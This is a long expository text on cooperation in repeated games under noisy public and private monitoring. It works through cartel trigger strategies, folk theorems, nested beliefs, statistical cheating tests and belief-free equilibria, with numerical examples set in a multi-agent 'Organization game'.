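An agent can use the pooled bonus to work out how many colleagues chose each action. In the earlier example, with φ = 0.1, Ana chose self, Ben balance, and Chloe and Dev group, and everyone's next bonus was 0.5. If Ana can see the bonus separately from the rest of her pay, she can divide it by 0.1 to get a total of 5. Subtracting her own individual reward of 3 and the group reward of 1 leaves 1 for her colleagues' individual rewards. Since self earns 3, balance 1 and group 0, one colleague must have chosen balance and the other two group.

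This way, she can nearly always work out the action configuration exactly, one step late. With these payoffs, the only ambiguous remainder is 3, which could come from one self and two group choices or from three balance choices. Other payoffs would remove this ambiguity. All four employees receive the same bonus, so they can all work out the same configuration.

The bonus makes the private reports more useful to Ana, though it doesn't show her who chose what. Suppose the reports were balance for Ben, group for Chloe and self for Dev. Ana can tell from the bonus that the report about Dev is wrong, since nobody else chose self. If she initially thought each colleague was equally likely to have chosen balance, the probability is now 0.877 for Ben, 0.110 for Dev and 0.014 for Chloe. If Ben were her only colleague, she would learn his action from the bonus without error, so the noise in private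 reports would matter only until the next bonus arrived.

Ana learns nothing new from the personal bonus, because she already knows her last reward and φ. She can still work out the group reward from her latest pay. With c = 0.5, this shows only whether self choices outnumbered group choices, because the balance and group outcomes both pay 1. If c were 0.25, the balance outcome would pay 1.5 and the group outcome 1. With two employees, she could then infer the following about Ben.

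| Ana's action | Group reward of 0 | Group reward of 1.5 | Group reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Ben chose self or balance | Ben chose group | Impossible |
| Balance | Ben chose self | Ben chose balance | Ben chose group |
| Group | Impossible | Ben chose self | Ben chose balance or group |

What Ana learns therefore depends on what she does herself. If she chooses balance, she finds out exactly what Ben did.

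The group reward and the order book both depend on the same outcome, so Ana must not count them as independent evidence. If orders go from "several" to "many", she knows from that change alone that the outcome was group, so the group reward adds no information.

The filter that He and colleagues use does not treat the past reward as evidence about other agents' last actions, for the same reason it does not use the change in orders. The networks that choose and evaluate actions do receive the past reward as input, so an agent could still learn to use it.

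### Beliefs about beliefs

Chloe is also forming beliefs about Ana. Suppose Chloe has the same two candidate models, "always self" and "always group", and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Ana has chosen group twice, but she doesn't know which reports Chloe received, so she can only work out the probability of each belief Chloe might now hold.

| Reports Chloe received about Ana | Probability | Chloe's belief in "always group" |
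|---|---|---|
| Group twice | 0.64 | 0.985 |
| Group and balance | 0.16 | 0.889 |
| Group and self, or balance twice | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Any other pair | 0.03 | 0.111 or less |

These probabilities matter if Ana is considering choosing self. Suppose Chloe stops working for the company when her belief in Ana falls below one half. If her belief is 0.985, one report of self lowers it only to 0.889, and she continues. If it is 0.5, the same report lowers it to 0.111, and she stops. To predict the consequences of choosing self, Ana therefore needs a belief about Chloe's belief. Sajja, Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly argue that in repeated public goods games, where people decide how much to contribute to a common fund, each person's choice depends partly on beliefs about what others believe.

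Chloe may also be working out Ana's beliefs, including Ana's beliefs about Chloe's. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that to update her belief, Ana has to simulate how Chloe updates hers, which requires simulating how Ana updates hers, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an agent can only approximate this endless nesting. They compare the difficulty to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, because a perfectly rational agent would have to model others who are modelling it.

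Limiting agents to a finite number of levels stops the chain of beliefs about beliefs, but the computation grows quickly with each level. With at most M models at each level, solving a problem of level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With five models, that is about 25 at level 2 and 125 at level 3. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) likewise describes belief spaces that grow exponentially with the order of belief.

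In practice, researchers model only the first few levels of agents' reasoning about each other. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training robots to work with people, stops at level 2, where the robot reasons about a human adapting to simple behaviours the robot might show. An agent can also be unsure how deeply others reason. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) assumes that their levels follow a Poisson distribution whose average is uncertain. If the average were known to be 1, about 92 percent of agents would be at level 2 or below. Large language models have trouble with long chains of nested beliefs. According to *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), when they get a question about such beliefs wrong, they often rely on evidence that supports a shallower chain.

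Modelling the other player's beliefs to even one level can make predictions much better. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared two kinds of player in the two-player tiger game. One treated the opponent as noise, with a constant probability of 0.8 of listening and 0.1 of opening each door. The other kept a belief about what the opponent believed. After one round of listening in a three-step game, this player put the probability that the opponent would listen again at 0.966. After a creak, it could also infer that the tiger had probably just moved, so the opponent would have to start listening afresh and would open no door in the next two steps. Two matching growls were then enough to justify opening a door. With only one step to play, modelling the opponent brought no advantage.

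### What is lost with models that do not reason

The crude models that He and colleagues give Ana, called *subintentional models*, stop the chain at the first step. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2017 survey, defines these as any non-recursive rule that turns a history of observations into probabilities of actions. Such a rule can in principle reproduce the behaviour of a colleague who reasons, as long as the colleague's circumstances stay the same. But if the company doubles the penalty for very low health, Ana can't use the rule to predict Ben's response, though she could with a model that includes his preferences and beliefs.

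Ana's candidates must also include the right rule. In the 2021 experiments by He and colleagues, the candidate rules depend on the last two order counts. With seven possible pairs of counts and three actions, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic rules of this kind, and each agent is given five. Three each choose a single action every time. The fourth chooses group when orders are meager, self when they are or have just been many, and balance in between. The fifth is the same but with self and group swapped.

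Bayes' rule can't add a model that is missing from an agent's list, because that model has a probability of zero and stays there. Suppose Ana considers only the models "always self" and "always group", but Ben chooses group 70 percent of the time and self the rest. At each step she will receive a report of group with probability 0.59 and of self with probability 0.31. After twenty steps her odds in favour of "always group" will typically be about 100,000 to 1, and she will be almost certain that Ben is about to choose group when the true probability is 0.7.

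The problem also affects models that do reason. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that an agent must include the other agent's true initial belief among its candidates, although it often doesn't know what that belief is. The paper's solution, which lies between simple rules and full nesting, models other agents as reasoning about one another's actions while seeing the true state, so no agent needs beliefs about another's beliefs. This approximation should work best when agents observe the state accurately, but employees in the Organization game often can't tell medium health from high.

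The experiments suggest that simple models can be good enough, since an incorrect rule can still predict well in the situations that come up most often. None of the five rules was correct, but He and colleagues report accurate predictions of the other agent's action in about 88.6 percent of episodes in the two-employee game, where a single private report is right only 80 percent of the time.

These models can't represent a colleague who reacts to private reports, because their histories contain Ben's own actions and the public signals but not the reports he receives about Ana. If Ana chooses self and this doesn't affect the orders, her models predict that Ben will carry on as before, so she sees no risk that he will notice and withdraw his effort. She could see this risk without a model in which Ben reasons. The simple rule "choose self after a report that Ana chose self" would be enough,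 and she could work out that choosing self would trigger it with probability 0.8.

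## Sustaining cooperation through a noisy public signal

Chloe will stay in the group role only if she would lose more later by switching to self than she would gain immediately. If her colleagues can see only the order book, all they can threaten is to stop cooperating when orders look bad. Green and Porter showed how such a threat works when the signal is noisy.

In a model of a cartel, firms restrict output as long as the market price stays above an agreed trigger. If the price falls below it, a price war begins, and every firm produces what it would in a one-off game. After a fixed number of periods, they all go back to restricting output. Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that a lower trigger price sets off fewer price wars but makes cheating more tempting, while longer wars deter cheating better but waste more profit.

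In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand, and every firm knows this. The firms still go through with the price war because a firm that expected low prices to go unpunished would overproduce. No firm wants to leave the war early on its own, since its output during the war is already its best reply to the others' output.

### What the noise costs

Suppose a cartel has two firms, with each firm's profit measured relative to what it would earn without the cartel. The price is either normal or low, and a low price is the bad signal.

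| In one step | Profits | Probability of a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict output | 1 each | 0.1 |
| One overproduces | 1.5 for that firm, −1 for the other | 0.5 |
| Both overproduce | 0 each | 0.8 |

The discount factor is γ = 0.9. It is convenient to state the value of a scheme as an average per step, so that earning 1 forever has a value of 1. If the firms respond to the first low price by overproducing forever, the value v of the cartel to each firm satisfies

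v = (1 − γ) · 1 + γ · (0.9 · v + 0.1 · 0)

which gives v = 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. Nobody cheats, and yet nearly half the profit disappears, because an innocent low price ends the cartel after ten steps on average.

This punishment is much harsher than it needs to be. Let D be the present value of what a firm loses when a low price comes. Overproducing once gains 0.5 and raises the probability of a low price from 0.1 to 0.5, so restricting output is worthwhile if

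0.5 ≤ (0.5 − 0.1) · D

and D must be at least 1.25. Under endless punishment D is 0.9 × 0.526 / 0.1, or about 4.7, nearly four times as much. Honest firms suffer this loss in one step out of ten, so the value of cooperating is 1 − 0.1 · D. The best the firms can do is to set D at exactly 1.25:

1 − 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.875

No scheme in which both firms always restrict or overproduce together can yield more than 0.875. A one-step price war is too short to deter cheating. A two-step price war is long enough but yields only about 0.854. The firms can reach 0.875 by using a public lottery to set the length of each price war, with a probability of about 0.35 for one step and 0.65 for two.

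The discount factor γ does not appear in the formula, so the best value is 0.875 whether γ is 0.6 or 0.99. If γ is below about 0.59, firms can't cooperate at all, because they don't care enough about the future for any threat to work. Patient firms still need a loss of 1.25 to deter a gain of 0.5, and they still incur it in one step out of ten. With endless punishment, patience lowers the value, which drops to 0.09 at γ = 0.99 because the firms care a great deal about the long run, when the cartel will almost certainly have collapsed.

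A clearer signal does help. In the table, the chance of a false alarm stays at 0.1, while the effect of one firm's cheating on the signal varies.

| Probability of a bad signal if one firm cheats | Best symmetric value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 or less | 0 |

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Prices usually have more than two levels. Suppose a low price can be either mildly low or very low. These have probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 when both firms are honest, and 0.28 and 0.22 when one cheats. The totals are still 0.1 and 0.5, so firms that respond to both levels in the same way still get 0.875. If they ignore mildly low prices, each firm must lose 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 after a very low one, twice as much as before. But very low prices occur only 2% of the time when both are honest, so the expected loss per step is 0.05 and the value rises to 0.95.

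David Pearce gave the general reason in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog note *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Punishing more mildly after a wider range of prices is less efficient because the wider range has a "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior". In the best symmetric scheme in the Green–Porter setting, the firms therefore respond to each price by either restarting the best equilibrium or beginning the worst one, so they only ever produce two quantities.

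Firms can also improve the evidence by waiting for more of it. A lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and faster reporting are equivalent when players see each other's actions perfectly. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that their effects differ when the signal is noisy, and that faster reporting can be harmful.

For example, suppose the two firms learn their prices only after every second step, and fight a price war only if both prices were low. Honest firms then set off a war with probability 0.01, and a firm that cheats in one of the two steps raises this to 0.05. The loss from a war has to be 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5, but its expected cost is 0.125 every two steps instead of every step. With γ = 0.95 the value comes to about 0.94. The firms now have to be patient, because at γ = 0.9 they have less than 12.5 to lose. They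 also must not learn the first price early, because if it were normal, they would know that no war could follow, and both would overproduce in the second step.

### Which payoffs a group can sustain

Trigger strategies are only one family of schemes, and there are too many others to check one at a time. Economists therefore usually look at *public strategies*, in which a player's action depends only on past public signals. A *perfect public equilibrium* is a set of public strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every point onwards, whatever signals have come before. Levin points out that a player gains nothing from using its private memory of its own past moves if the others ignore theirs. In other equilibria players do use private memories, and economists understand these equilibria less well.

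To verify a perfect public equilibrium with discounting, it is enough to check that no *one-shot deviation* is profitable. In a one-shot deviation, a player departs from its strategy once and then returns to it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) uses this principle to study a company that runs AI models for customers, where the company's conduct is private and only audit results are public.

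In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) search for equilibrium payoffs instead of strategies. In any equilibrium, a player's value combines what it earns today with a promised future value that depends on today's signal. The promised value must itself be the value of some equilibrium, or the players would have no reason to keep the promise. A set of values is *self-generating* if the players can achieve each value in it with suitable actions today and promised values from the same set, and no player gains from a one-shot deviation. Every value in a self-generating set is an equilibrium value.

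In the simplest useful case, each firm restricts output after a normal price and overproduces after a low one. Levin analyses this rule for a noisy prisoner's dilemma, and the two firms could also use it. At γ = 0.9, the rule is worth 0.757 to each firm after a normal price and 0.486 after a low one. The following table shows a check of both values.

| Last price | Following the rule | Deviating once |
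|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.757 + 0.1 × 0.486) = 0.757 | 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.757 + 0.5 × 0.486) = 0.709 |
| Low | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.757 + 0.8 × 0.486) = 0.486 | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.757 + 0.5 × 0.486) = 0.459 |

The set {0.486, 0.757} is therefore self-generating. The rule is simpler than the lottery but yields less than 0.875, partly because a war lasts until a normal price occurs, which takes five steps on average while both firms overproduce.

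The set of all equilibrium values is the largest self-generating set. Abreu and colleagues show that the players can sustain any value in it by promising only its extreme points, which they call the *bang-bang* property. In the same article, they show that under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must work this way, and the set never shrinks as players become more patient. To compute the set, they start with one that is too large and repeatedly discard the values that promises from the current set can't support. In the cartel, the upper bound on the highest symmetric value starts at 1, and each round replaces the current bound x with 0.9 · x + 0.0875. The bound falls to 0.9875, then to about 0.976, and converges to 0.875.

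### Telling one player's deviation from another's

In the cartel, the value is below 1 because a low price reduces both firms' profits. Suppose instead that the public signal includes sales figures, which sometimes make one firm look guilty. If both firms are honest, each comes under suspicion with probability 0.05. A firm that overproduces raises its own probability to 0.45 and leaves the other's unchanged. The firms agree that a firm under suspicion pays the other 1.25. Cheating then costs an expected 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, which equals the gain from cheating. When both are honest, each firm pays 1.25 as often as it receives it, so the payments cancel on average and each firm keeps the full value of 1.

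If the firms can't pay each other money, they can shift future profit instead, for example by letting the wronged firm sell more for a while. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that this works in general. A *folk theorem* is a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure when the others treat it as badly as they can. Their theorem requires the public signal to meet two conditions.

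- Each player's actions leave distinguishable statistical traces. No action produces the same distribution of signals as some mixture of that player's other actions.
- For every pair of players, there is some way for the group to act under which the signals also separate one player's deviations from the other's.

Even when both conditions hold, players can generally only get close to full cooperation. To show this, Levin considers an outcome at the very edge of what is feasible, where players can average that payoff only by receiving it in every step. Their promised future must then be equally good after every signal. No signal then carries a threat, so somebody will deviate unless the outcome was already an equilibrium of the one-off game.

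The theorem changes how one should read the older inefficiency results. In the partnership of Radner, Myerson and Maskin, the two possible signals, success and failure, are too few to separate the partners' many levels of effort. The Green–Porter cartel has plenty of possible prices, and Fudenberg and colleagues write that equilibria like the cartel's are inefficient "only because they are symmetric", and that even slight asymmetry restores the folk theorem. The blog note *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010) reproduces the passage.

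Unequal treatment can help identify which firm deviated, even when the price depends only on total output. Suppose that each firm can produce 3, 4 or 5 units, and the plan is for one to produce 3 and the other 5. The first can deviate only by producing more, which tends to lower the price, and the second only by producing less, which tends to raise it. A surprisingly low price is therefore evidence that the first firm deviated. If both were supposed to produce 4, a low price would not help tell which firm had deviated.

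*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about the more elaborate schemes. It studies which equilibria remain equilibria at every high enough discount factor. With imperfect public monitoring and no shared random device, these equilibria generically use only unrandomised actions or equilibria of the one-off game. A player who randomises must be exactly indifferent between actions, and a small change in patience normally destroys that indifference. The two-step price war above passes this test because it deters cheating at γ = 0.9 and at every higher value. The folk theorem is more vulnerable, because the group may need to randomise to tell two players' deviations apart.

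### What the order book can reveal

The order book in the Organization game depends only on counts of actions. Suppose health is very low and all four employees are meant to choose group. If they do, health rises two levels to medium and orders become "several". If one chooses self instead, health rises only to low and orders stay "meager". Everyone then knows that somebody deviated, but the orders would have been the same whether it was Ana, Ben, Chloe or Dev. Any response based on the order book alone therefore has to treat all four alike, including the three who did nothing wrong.

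If the company's health starts at low, an employee can choose self in that step without any immediate change in the public signal. Full cooperation raises health to high and a single self choice raises it to medium, but the order book shows "several" orders at both levels.

When employees have different roles, the signal can narrow down who deviated. At medium health, with Ana on self, Ben on balance, and Chloe and Dev on group, the company's health should rise to high. If a single deviation makes orders "meager," Chloe or Dev must have switched to self, because Ben switching to self would leave health unchanged and no change by Ana could lower it. But their colleagues can't tell from the orders which of the two switched, so they would have to withdraw cooperation from both or neither.

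Under the conditions of Fudenberg and colleagues, separating two employees' deviations takes at least five possible signals when each employee has three actions, and the order book has only three. The pooled bonus would be enough in the version of the game that has one. With suitable payoffs, it reveals the action configuration, and four employees can produce 15 of these. If Ana is supposed to choose self and Ben group, each of their possible deviations leads to a different configuration. The bonus could therefore support nearly full cooperation in a game that repeats the same stage each time. It is harder to say whether it does so here, because the company's health carries over from one step to the next.

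Under the exact rules of the game, the threat of a collective response would barely reduce payoffs, because there are no false alarms when everyone follows the plan. If the public signal is noisy, as in some of the experiments by He and colleagues, or if employees make mistakes, bad signals occur without deliberate cheating, and the calculation from the cartel example applies. Cooperation is harder to sustain with a large staff, because one extra self choice then barely changes the probability of a bad signal. In the cartel example, cooperation is impossible when one player's cheating raises that probability only from 0.10 to 0.15.

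### Detecting cheating with statistical tests

The folk theorem establishes that cooperative equilibria exist but gives players no simple rule to follow. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) look for such a rule in *Test-then-Punish*, using a hypothesis test to detect cheating. Auditors and anti-doping agencies similarly accumulate data until innocent behaviour is an unlikely explanation for it.

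In this setting, the players agree on the probabilities with which each will randomise. Everyone then sees the resulting actions but not the probabilities actually used. If Ben has agreed to choose self half the time and group the rest, three self choices in a row could be chance or the beginning of a pattern. Each player tests whether the others' actions fit the agreed probabilities. They all continue as long as no test rejects the agreement, and after the first rejection they all switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-off game.

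One version of the test takes the probability of each action Ben chooses, estimated from his earlier actions, divides it by the agreed probability, and multiplies these ratios together. If Ben keeps to the agreement, the probability that this product ever reaches a threshold of 40 is at most 1/40, however long the game lasts. With two players under test, the chance of ever punishing by mistake is then at most 5 percent. If Ben chooses self every time, the product after n steps is 2ⁿ / (n + 1), which is about 28 after eight steps and passes 40 at the ninth.

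Capitaine and colleagues show that, if players are patient enough, this strategy can achieve payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs at least as good as the punishment. Patience matters more here than when cheating is visible at once, because a player can profit from cheating until the test detects it. At a discount factor of 0.9, a punishment that begins ten steps from now has about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

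These results use a relaxed definition of equilibrium. Players may still gain by deviating, but only up to a small tolerance, which covers deviations too slight for a test to detect. The definition also considers only deviations in which a player changes their probabilities once and then keeps the new ones. Such an equilibrium doesn't deter a player who behaves well for a long time and then exploits that record, since it takes many bad steps to outweigh a long clean history.

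A second version deals with this by dividing the game into blocks and forgetting earlier ones. At the end of each block, the players compare how often each action occurred with the agreed probabilities, and punish forever if the difference is too large. This deters any kind of deviation and yields a stronger form of equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than the tolerance by deviating at any point in the game, except after a small set of improbable histories. However, if the agreement requires players to actually randomise, a false alarm is certain to trigger permanent punishment of innocent players eventually, though on average late enough that the discounted loss is small.

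The guarantee for the block version also requires extremely patient agents. With four players, three actions and a tolerance of 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula gives a block length of about 2.8 million steps, and the discount factor must then be within about two billionths of 1. These values are sufficient for the proof, but shorter blocks may work in practice. The paper has no experiments testing how short they could be.

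The strategy also needs more information than the employees have. It relies on every player seeing every action correctly, so that they all compute the same test results and switch to punishment in the same step. Ana and Chloe receive different, partly wrong reports about Ben, so they could judge him differently. Capitaine and colleagues leave private signals to future work.

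## Sustaining cooperation through private reports

Private reports can show which employee let the company down, while the order book can show only that somebody did. If Ana receives a report that Ben chose self, she has reason to suspect him rather than Chloe or Dev, but nobody else receives that report. When a low price starts a price war, every firm sees the same price and knows that the others will fight. Ana, however, doesn't know what Ben has heard about her or what Chloe has heard about Ben, so the employees may disagree about whether a punishment is due.

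The difficulty appears even with two employees, Ana and Ben, who each choose to cooperate or defect at every step. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator earns −0.5. After each step, each receives a private report of what the other did. Each report is wrong with probability ε = 0.1, and errors in the two reports are independent. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, and values are averages per step, as in the cartel example.

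### Why the threat unravels

Suppose both follow *grim trigger*, which means they cooperate until the first bad report and then defect forever. After the first step, Ana receives a bad report about Ben. She knows Ben follows the same strategy and therefore cooperated, so the report must be an error. Because errors are independent, this error gives her no information about the report Ben received. She cooperated, so with probability 0.9 Ben received a good report and will cooperate again.

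Ana would hold the same beliefs after a good report. Grim trigger requires her to cooperate after a good report and defect after a bad one, but with the same beliefs in both cases, cooperating can't be strictly better after one report and defecting strictly better after the other. With these payoffs she should ignore the bad report, because she can expect 0.36 a step if she carries on as though it had been good, against 0.15 if she starts defecting.

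Ben can work this out too. If Ana will ignore a bad report about the first step, he can defect in that step and gain 0.5 without consequence. Ana can do the same, so neither cooperates in the first step. Once both expect defection there, the same reasoning applies to the second step, and so on.

More accurate reports don't make grim trigger work again unless errors are impossible. Even if only one report in a million were wrong, Ana would attribute a bad report to error, because she is sure there was no defection. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, proves this for a two-step game whose second step stands for the rest of the relationship. If reports are independent, players defect at the start of every strict equilibrium. Hitoshi Matsushima had already extended the argument to infinitely repeated games in 1991. If the one-off game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises,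 then players who don't randomise or let irrelevant information affect their actions can only repeat that equilibrium forever.

Players can sustain cooperation if they randomise, respond to information that is irrelevant to them, or have reports that are not independent.

### Mixing at the start

If Ben might have been defecting from the beginning, a bad report about him is evidence that he was. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, sum this up as "cooperation requires defection". In their example, two traders exchange lychees for mangoes, and good fruit sometimes spoils on the way. A trader who is sure that the other sent good fruit will blame the journey for a bad delivery and won't punish the other trader.

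In *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, Sekiguchi (1997) used this idea to construct the first nearly efficient equilibrium of its kind. Before the game starts, each player secretly randomises between grim trigger and defecting forever. The probability of defecting is just high enough to make the other player indifferent between the two strategies.

The scheme works well when reports are accurate and players are rather impatient, so let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.35. Each player defects from the start with a probability of about 0.042. If Ana cooperates and receives a bad report, the probability that Ben is a permanent defector rises from 0.042 to 0.81, and she does best to defect. After a good report, the probability that he will defect in the next step is only about 0.01, mainly because he may have received a false report about her, so she continues to cooperate.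 Each player's expected payoff is 0.94 a step, close to the 1 they would earn if both always cooperated.

A bad report after a long run of good ones is harder to interpret, because by then Ana is almost certain that Ben started out cooperating. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, explains why she should still defect. The report may be wrong and Ben may still be cooperating, or Ben may have received a false report about her one step earlier and stopped. Each explanation needs exactly one error, so they are about equally likely. A probability of about one half that Ben has stopped is far more than she needs to justify defecting.

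Players with γ = 0.9 are too patient for this scheme, because they have so much to lose from ending the relationship that they would rather give each other the benefit of the doubt. They can avoid this problem by playing ten copies of the scheme side by side, one in steps 1, 11, 21 and so on, another in steps 2, 12, 22, and likewise for the rest. Each copy then has an effective discount factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

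The scheme needs accurate reports. With γ still at 0.35 and noise at the Organization game's level of 0.2, always defecting would be worth 1.05 against a partner who is certain to have started with grim trigger, while grim trigger would be worth only 0.89. Obara (1999) shows that groups of any size can use the same mixture in a prisoner's dilemma if reports are nearly perfect.

Agents that learn by trial and error would be unlikely to reach this mixture or stay at it. If Ben's probability of defecting is slightly below 0.042, Ana earns more by always starting with grim trigger, and if it is slightly above, by always defecting. Learners who follow their rewards would therefore move away from the mixture that makes the punishments credible.

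### Keeping the other player indifferent

In Ely and Välimäki's *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), by contrast, players don't need to work out what the other has seen. Wolitzky presents a version in which each player is in one of two states, Good or Bad. In the Good state, Ben cooperates, and after a bad report about Ana he moves to the Bad state with probability p. In the Bad state, he defects, and after a good report he returns to the Good state with probability q.

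Let V_G be the value of the game to Ana when Ben is in the Good state, and V_B its value when he is in the Bad state. Let g be the extra reward for defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are 0.5 here. Ben chooses p and q so that Ana is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in both of his states:

(1 − γ) · g = γ · (1 − 2ε) · p · (V_G − V_B)

(1 − γ) · l = γ · (1 − 2ε) · q · (V_G − V_B)

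The left side of each equation is what Ana gains now by defecting, and the right side is what she loses later. Defecting raises the probability of a bad report from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. In the Good state, she loses V_G − V_B with probability p after a bad report. In the Bad state, she gains the same amount with probability q after a good report, and defecting makes a good report less likely.

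With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the solution is V_G = 0.9375, V_B = 0.0625, and p = q ≈ 0.079. Ben therefore forgives about twelve bad reports out of thirteen. Whether Ana cooperates or defects, she gets 0.9375 when Ben is in the Good state and 0.0625 when he is in the Bad state, so she doesn't need to guess what reports he has received. Because she is indifferent, she is willing to follow the same rule, which keeps Ben indifferent in turn. Game theorists call such an equilibrium *belief-free*.

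The value of the Good state is 1 − g · ε/(1 − 2ε). As in the best symmetric value in the cartel example, the subtracted term is the gain from cheating times the false alarm rate, divided by the amount by which cheating raises the probability of a bad signal. Private reports thus need not lower these two players' payoffs any more than equally accurate public reports would under a symmetric scheme. At ε = 0.2 the value is still 0.83.

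Belief-free strategies work less well outside the prisoner's dilemma. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) shows that in most other games these strategies don't support every folk-theorem payoff, even as noise disappears.

There is also a deeper reason to doubt these equilibria. Ana gains nothing by punishing Ben, yet she does so with a carefully chosen probability, in response to a report that she knows may be wrong. Wolitzky asks what would happen if players had small, random preferences for one action or the other at each step. These preferences would presumably decide what an indifferent player does, so punishments would no longer depend on the reports. Heller, in *Instability of belief-free equilibria*, proves that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, meaning that small changes in how opponents behave can undermine them.

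A learner has the same problem. If Ben plays the belief-free strategy, Ana earns the same on average whatever she does, so her rewards don't move her towards the probabilities that would keep Ben indifferent. If she drifts away from those probabilities, Ben no longer has a reason to keep to his.

### Sharing enough information to agree

The unravelling argument depends on errors being independent. Bhaskar and van Damme also consider correlated errors, such as a heatwave that spoils both shipments. Suppose both traders sent good fruit and each shipment spoils with probability 0.1. A trader who receives bad fruit then believes that the other did too with probability 0.1 + 0.9ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0 this is 0.1, so the trader has no reason to punish. With ρ = 0.9 it is 0.91, so the trader expects the other to start punishing and should do the same.

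This is the idea behind *almost-public monitoring*, which George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied in 2002. Each player has a separate signal, but the signals nearly always agree. According to Wolitzky's summary, an equilibrium based on public signals remains an equilibrium under almost-public monitoring if each player strictly prefers to follow it and it depends only on a limited number of recent signals. A strict preference still holds when beliefs change slightly, and limited memory prevents a small disagreement from lasting. Grim trigger fails the memory condition because a bad signal in step 3 still matters in step 300. The two-state rule from the cartel example, in which firms restrict output after a normal price and overproduce after a low one, satisfies both conditions.

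Learners could find a rule as simple as this, but private reports in the Organization game don't meet the assumption, because the errors in what Ana and Chloe hear about Ben are independent. The employees do all see the order book, and they can sometimes infer from it that a punishment is due. In the earlier example, orders stayed meager at very low health, so the employees could infer that somebody had deviated from the plan to choose group. If Ana's reports were self for Ben and group for Chloe and Dev, and she thought all three equally likely to have chosen self, she can now be 97 percent sure that it was Ben. If he is guilty, Chloe and Dev each received a report of self about him with probability 0.8. All three innocent employees have the right report about Ben only about half the time, so they would still need a plan for the cases in which they suspect different people.

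Agents could reduce their disagreement about each other's actions by sharing their private reports. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved folk theorems for players who announce their private signals. The announcements create a public history, so players can again use the methods for public signals.

The players must also want to report honestly, and Bhaskar and van Damme show how this can fail. Suppose their two traders meet only twice, and a complaint after the first exchange cancels the second. A trader who receives bad fruit knows that the other sent good fruit and that a complaint would deprive them both of the second exchange, so the trader keeps quiet. Neither trader then has a reason to send good fruit.

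One remedy is to ensure that people's reports don't affect their own payoffs, so they gain nothing by lying. For example, Ana and Chloe could report on Ben, who would pay a penalty to Dev if both report that he chose self. Requiring both reports, rather than one, means an innocent Ben would pay in 1 percent of steps instead of 10 percent. A guilty Ben would pay in 64 percent. The penalty needs to be about 0.8 to deter a gain of 0.5, but the group loses nothing because Dev receives it.

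Real cartels have done something similar. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to make their sales known to all members, and used sales between firms to transfer profits (cited in Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*). The agents in the Organization game have no channel for messages. They would need one, and would have to learn what the messages mean and why they should believe them.

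### How much cooperation is possible in principle

All these approaches left open whether players could cooperate without communicating if their reports were neither nearly perfect nor nearly public. Kandori described this in 2002 as "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, answered it for two players by showing that the folk theorem holds without messages or a public lottery for almost all private signal structures, if each player can receive enough different signals. An employee's report on a colleague takes only three values, which may be too few. The theorem also covers only games that repeat unchanged, which the Organization game does not.

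A hidden state doesn't by itself rule out cooperation. *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* (Sugaya and Yamamoto, 2020) studies players who learn a fixed state of the world from noisy private signals. It shows that the folk theorem still holds for almost all signal distributions, and that the state eventually becomes almost common knowledge. Learning a fixed state is easier than tracking a company whose health rises and falls with what the players do.

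Folk theorems apply to very patient players. For players with a given degree of patience, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a limit on what any scheme can achieve, with public or private signals:

average gain from deviating ≤ √( γ/(1 − γ) · detectability · variance of payoffs )

*Detectability* measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the sum, over all signals, of the squared change in a signal's probability divided by its original probability. The variance of a player's payoff over the course of the game matters because a threat requires payoffs to differ between good and bad times.

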